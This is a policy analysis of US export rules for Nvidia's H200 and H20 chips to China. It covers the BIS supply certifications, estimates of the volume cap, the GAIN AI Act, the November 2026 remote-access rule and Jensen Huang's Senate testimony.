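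The revenue argument is weaker because Huawei has trouble making enough chips, not selling them. 赛格大道 puts Chinese demand for domestic AI chips at more than 4.2 million a year and the capacity of SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, at about 2.6 million. Nvidia could fill much of the 1.6 million gap without taking customers from Huawei. If the missing chips matched the average performance of Huawei's 2026 chips, filling the whole gap would take more than 900,000 H200s and cut the American lead from about 21 times to 12. Sales large enough to hurt Huawei would therefore give China a great deal of computing power.

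Beijing can also keep Huawei in business whatever Washington does. Phillips-Robins and IFP both predicted that Beijing would protect demand for Chinese chips, and in 2026 it rationed the H200. McGuire and IFP were less accurate about how long Beijing would keep restricting American chips. McGuire thought its refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, and IFP expected such restrictions to be brief or to shrink. ITIF understood Beijing better, writing that the government would rather have companies buy Chinese chips even if they were worse. But this weakens ITIF's own case, since Chinese companies can't become dependent on chips that their government won't let in.

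TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shipments in China fell by 44 percent in a year, to 678,000 chips in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Few of Nvidia's chips can have been H200s, because hardly any had arrived by then. The shift fits Jensen Huang's warning, reported in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, although Beijing itself did much to protect that market.

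### Leicht's argument for exporting inference chips

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, offers a reason to sell that doesn't depend on Nvidia's profits. American officials had long told Beijing that export controls targeted the most advanced AI, not the Chinese economy. The H20 is mainly an inference chip, meaning it runs finished models. Leicht argues in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* that Beijing would see a ban on it as an attack on China's economic growth. Beijing might respond by sabotaging American AI projects, restricting rare materials or hastening its plans for Taiwan. In his view, an American government that believes it is winning should not want to take that risk.

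Leicht isn't sure the argument succeeds. The objection he takes most seriously is that every H20 serving Chinese users frees a Huawei chip for sale abroad, where it competes with American ones. Another is that H20s let Chinese labs move their better chips from serving users to training. Leicht replies that limiting China's total computing power would amount to limiting its economy, and he wants Washington to avoid sending that message.

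Leicht's argument is much less persuasive for the H200, which is powerful enough to train leading models. He had in mind that America would supply chips for running models and hold back the ones for training them. Beijing reportedly prefers almost the reverse, with H200s used for training and Chinese chips for running models.

Nvidia's assurance that American customers lose nothing addresses the worry about late deliveries to American labs, but it doesn't settle how large the American lead over China would be. McGuire would object to three million H200s for China even if every American order arrived on time. Huang came closer to addressing the lead on 3 December 2026. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told a Senate committee that the United States should be first in line for the best chips and should have more of them than anyone else, a standard that a lead of 1.7 times would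 meet as well as a lead of 31 times.

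## How do American rules test for displacement, and do they consider power?

Huang's principle that America should be first in line resembles a bill that Nvidia opposed in 2025. The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, would have required companies seeking a licence to export advanced AI chips to certify that they had offered the chips to American buyers first and that no American orders were still waiting.

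The bill's coverage changed as it moved through Congress. An early version covered foreign buyers in general and called for the government to refuse all licences for chips with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more. American export rules use this score to compare chips. It is a chip's dense speed in teraflops multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H200 does 1,979 teraflops in an 8-bit format, so it scores 15,832. An H20 scores about 2,400, so it would not have been refused outright. The version that the Senate passed in October 2025, as part of its annual defence bill, applied first refusal to sales to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The White House opposed it, and the final defence bill left it out that December, around the time Trump announced the H200 sales.

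A right of first refusal indirectly takes some account of electricity, because a company with nowhere to plug in a chip will often decline to buy it. But a company waiting for a B200 may also decline an H200, even though the memory in that H200 could have gone into its B200. First refusal therefore works better for chips in stock than for new production.

A later bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would let Congress review and block chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026, but it was still a proposal when IFP wrote in March. IFP describes both bills, and the supply tests that BIS adopted in January, as efforts to put American computing needs first.

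### The January 2026 certifications

The BIS rule covers chips that score below 21,000 and whose memory transfers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, while the B200, at 36,000 and 8,000, is over both limits. An exporter that wants to sell a qualifying chip to a user in China can get case-by-case review if it makes a series of certifications. Otherwise BIS starts from a presumption that it will refuse. Three of the certifications concern American supply:

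- **Orders:** The exporter will not fill a Chinese order if that would delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times.
- **Factory capacity:** Foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for end users in the United States will not go to the chips for China.
- **Volume:** Total exports of the chip to China and Macau will be no more than half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States.

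Selling H200s to China would fail the first test if even one American customer had to wait longer for a Rubin. The second test covers more than AI chips. IFP points out that the legal definition of an advanced chip includes phone processors, gaming chips and some memory, so wafers that would have gone into Americans' iPhones count as much as wafers for Google's TPUs. An exporter could therefore break its promise by delaying phone chips, even if no AI lab lost computing power.

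Other phrases make the tests easier to pass. The rule does not define a "normal" lead time when customers are already waiting for millions of Blackwells. The term "foundry capacity" ordinarily means contract factories such as TSMC's. SK Hynix and Micron make memory of their own design, so their output may fall outside the second test, even though memory is where the H200 competes most directly with the B200. The first test would cover a memory shortage that delayed one of Nvidia's own American orders, but both tests might miss a shortage that delayed Google's TPUs.

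The timing of an application may matter too. The exporter certifies that capacity "will not be diverted", but a chip that already exists needs no more capacity. Read literally, the rule might let Nvidia build H200s first and apply for the licence afterwards, as if they were old stock. IFP wants officials to rule out that reading by checking for lost American production from every H200 made since the rule came out, along with the 250,000 from early 2026.

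### How large is the cap?

BIS did not publish a number for the cap, so IFP estimated one from sales. Epoch AI puts worldwide sales of the H100 and H200 at 4.3 million by the end of 2025. IFP assumes that roughly half, or about 2.1 million, were H200s and that three-quarters of those went to the United States. Half of the American total gives an estimated cap of 787,500 H200s. The same method gives about 29,600 for AMD's MI325X, the other main chip that qualifies.

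The weakest step is the assumption that half the chips were H200s, because Nvidia doesn't publish the split. A 40 percent share would put the cap at about 645,000, and a 60 percent share would put it at about 970,000. IFP allows for this kind of error by setting a ceiling of about a million for the two companies' chips together.

The rule's introduction uses the number of chips, while its legal text uses their total processing performance. The two methods give the same result for a single chip model.

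Exports may have come closer to the cap than sales did. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, so the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting there would count toward the cap if Nvidia shipped them under the January rule. Together with the chips Nvidia sold, they would equal up to nine-tenths of IFP's central estimate of the cap.

The cap does little to prevent displacement. It depends on how many H200s have been shipped to Americans since the chip went on sale in 2024, so it would be the same size whether American companies had too many chips in 2026 or far too few. It does limit how much computing power China gains. IFP calculated that the permitted exports would give Chinese labs about four times as much computing power as China could produce itself in 2026. That estimate now looks too high, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips that year to match 880,000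 H100s, about as much as a million H200s would provide.

### Can an exporter know what TSMC would do?

IFP says an exporter can't know how TSMC or a memory maker would divide freed capacity among its customers. If Nvidia gave up a wafer slot, TSMC might offer it to Broadcom, Apple or a Chinese phone company, and would have no reason to tell Nvidia which.

But Nvidia can say how the capacity it has already booked would otherwise be used, because it decides what to build there. After it reportedly moved capacity from the H200 to Rubin in March 2026, it knew that the alternative to making new H200s in its own slots was making Rubin chips. It would have had difficulty certifying honestly unless it had spare capacity, which is hard to believe because TSMC had turned down its additional orders.

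CNAS doubts that anyone could credibly certify, during a shortage this severe, that sales to China would not hurt American supply. That seems right for newly made chips. For old stock, the exporter needs to know only its own inventory and orders, and the second test hardly applies. IFP would go further than the rule here and count a loss if even one American would have bought the chip at the Chinese price. The rule protects "existing or new orders", so it does not cover an American who was quoted $32,000 and decided not to order.

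Critics at CSIS call the whole approach of putting American buyers first protectionist. They have a point about the January rule's reach, because it protects American phone buyers as well as AI labs and has no exception for trivial delays. Applied literally during a shortage, it could stop nearly all new production for China. But the rule as a whole made exports easier, because BIS adopted it to allow sales that it had previously presumed it would refuse.

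BIS seems not to have applied the tests that literally, since it approved sales to 10 Chinese companies by May. The rule lets BIS demand supporting data and use "any methods it deems appropriate" to confirm what an exporter says. However, licence applications are confidential, so outsiders can't see what Nvidia certified or whether BIS asked TSMC about it. The Information reported that Jeffrey Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, which is a reason to doubt that the checks were thorough. An exporter can also apply with only a promise to submit the certification before shipping, so an approval doesn't prove that BIS had received one.

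### What if the American buyer has no power?

The January rule counts an order even if the buyer has no electricity for the chips. It protects "any" American order for use in the United States and does not require the buyer's building to be finished or connected to the grid. Its only reference to electricity is a requirement to report the exported chip's peak power consumption, which identifies the product and does not cover American data centres.

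The rule tests for displacement, not whether it reduces the computing power Americans can use. A delay counts as displacement even if every delayed chip would have gone into storage. The rule is therefore stricter than the labs' immediate needs require, though it may still protect them later, when the data center opens.

A power shortage can also put an order outside the rule's protection. American companies that can't find enough electricity at home often build abroad, but the first test and the cap count only chips for "end use in the United States", a phrase the rule does not define. IFP reads it as excluding chips that American companies install in other countries, though it thinks some may qualify if people in the United States use them remotely. The second test refers instead to "end users in the United States", which better fits an American lab with a foreign data centre.

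The difference matters because location and nationality don't always match. According to Nanos and colleagues, a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The table shows which chips would count as American under each reading.

| Who uses the chip, and where it is | If the chip's location decides | If the user's location decides |
|---|---|---|
| American lab, data centre in Texas | Counts | Counts |
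| American lab, data centre in Abu Dhabi | Does not count | Counts |
| Chinese company, data centre in Texas | Counts | Does not count |

If the first test depends on the chip's location, a lab that moves a project from Texas to Abu Dhabi for lack of power loses the test's protection, while a Chinese company in Texas gains it. That is a strange result for a rule meant to put Americans first. The second reading avoids this problem but is harder to apply, because a cloud company may rent the same chip to an American firm one day and a foreign one the next.

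### What licence officers could ask

IFP drew up questions to make the certifications meaningful. For chips in stock, it wants BIS to ask how many the exporter has, how long Americans are waiting for its products compared with the past two years, and what prices it is offering American and Chinese buyers. IFP also wants BIS to ask about recent enquiries from American buyers who never placed an order, which would cover some of the customers the rule's wording misses.

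For new production, the questions follow IFP's three conditions for displacement, and IFP wants BIS to put several of these questions directly to TSMC and the memory makers. It also suggests that when an exporter can't answer one, BIS should consider counting the uncertainty against the licence. An exporter that has to prove what TSMC would have done will usually be denied a licence, because nobody can fully prove that.

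None of IFP's questions is about electricity. The closest is where an American buyer would install the chips. BIS could also ask when that site will have power and cooling, and whether the buyer would install the chips in new space, use them to replace older ones, or store them.

Suppose sales to China would delay American orders for 75,000 B200s by six months. The buyers of 50,000 have powered buildings ready, while the other 25,000 are for a site that opens in nine months. The January rule would count all 75,000 as delayed American orders. A test that also considered power would count an immediate loss of 50,000 chips for six months, because the other 25,000 would still arrive before their site opened.

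That answer holds only if no one else could have used the other 25,000 in the meantime. If Nvidia would have sent them to another American company with empty racks and supplied the second site later, the loss is the full 75,000. BIS would therefore have to ask about all the American customers waiting for chips. Otherwise an exporter could cite only the customer whose building was late.

Nvidia should already have much of this information, since it considers whether a buyer's data centre is ready, and TSMC may have some from its own inspections. Buyers would be tempted to give optimistic opening dates to protect their place in the queue, so BIS would do better to ask for proof of grid agreements or generator deliveries than for forecasts. These checks would add to the complaint that licensing slows everybody down, although only the sale to China has to wait for them.

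### The rule of 19 November 2026

The interim rule of November 2026 deals with who can use American chips abroad and sets no new test for American supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists four main changes, none of which concerns the January supply certifications:

- Exporters need a licence for chips going to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country.
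- They also need one for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is an American company and the exporter reports the sale.
- Chip factories and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that a chip designed by a customer in certain countries is not a restricted AI chip.
- The bureau formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for worldwide licensing that the government never enforced.

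The threshold for "significant" is low. Morrison Foerster gives it as a total processing performance of 12 million, which is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. The B200s would draw about two-thirds of a megawatt, which is tiny compared with the gigawatt sites that leading labs are building. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence.

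The rule could still leave more chips for Americans, because the new licences should reduce the number that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. They also say data-centre operators there with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Some of those chips may go to American companies, which can still build in the five countries without a licence. Companies that need power abroad may also benefit from the data centres already built there.

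The exemptions, though, are based on national security rather than the supply of chips to American buyers. Data centres that run commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products people see online, don't need the new remote-access licence even if they serve a Chinese company. An American lab waiting for a chip loses the same computing power whether that chip is used to recommend videos or train a model.

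### What Huang told the Senate about supply

The Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December 2026 was mostly about smuggling. Senators from both parties asked about chips reaching China and about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also raised Chinese developers' remote use of chips in Southeast Asia.

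Huang and Banks, the sponsor of the GAIN AI Act, discussed chip supply in a debate on export policy. IANS's *Huang says US should keep newest AI chips first* (2026) quotes Huang as saying that America should have "the most advanced, first and most", while American companies should be free to sell older generations of chips around the world. Banks asked why, in that case, Nvidia had reportedly spent $5 million lobbying against a bill to do "exactly what you're saying right now". Huang said he did not know the details of the bill.

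Huang would give Americans priority only for new generations of chips, while the bill would have given them priority for older advanced chips too. His policy wouldn't prevent displacement, because making older chips can still use up capacity that newer ones need, so Americans could get priority for every Rubin chip and still end up with fewer of them. The policy makes much more sense for old chips that Nvidia has already built.

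Huang also told the committee that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent three or four years earlier to "practically zero", which he called a disadvantage for the United States. His figure is hard to reconcile with TechNode's 34 percent for the first half of 2026, unless he meant the weeks since Nvidia stopped its licensed shipments. When Senator Bernie Moreno asked whether the Pentagon should decide when a chip is old enough to sell abroad, Huang said he would support whatever policy the government set.

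Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, is better placed than Huang to explain how officials checked Nvidia's supply certifications. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee has authorised a subpoena in case Lutnick does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.
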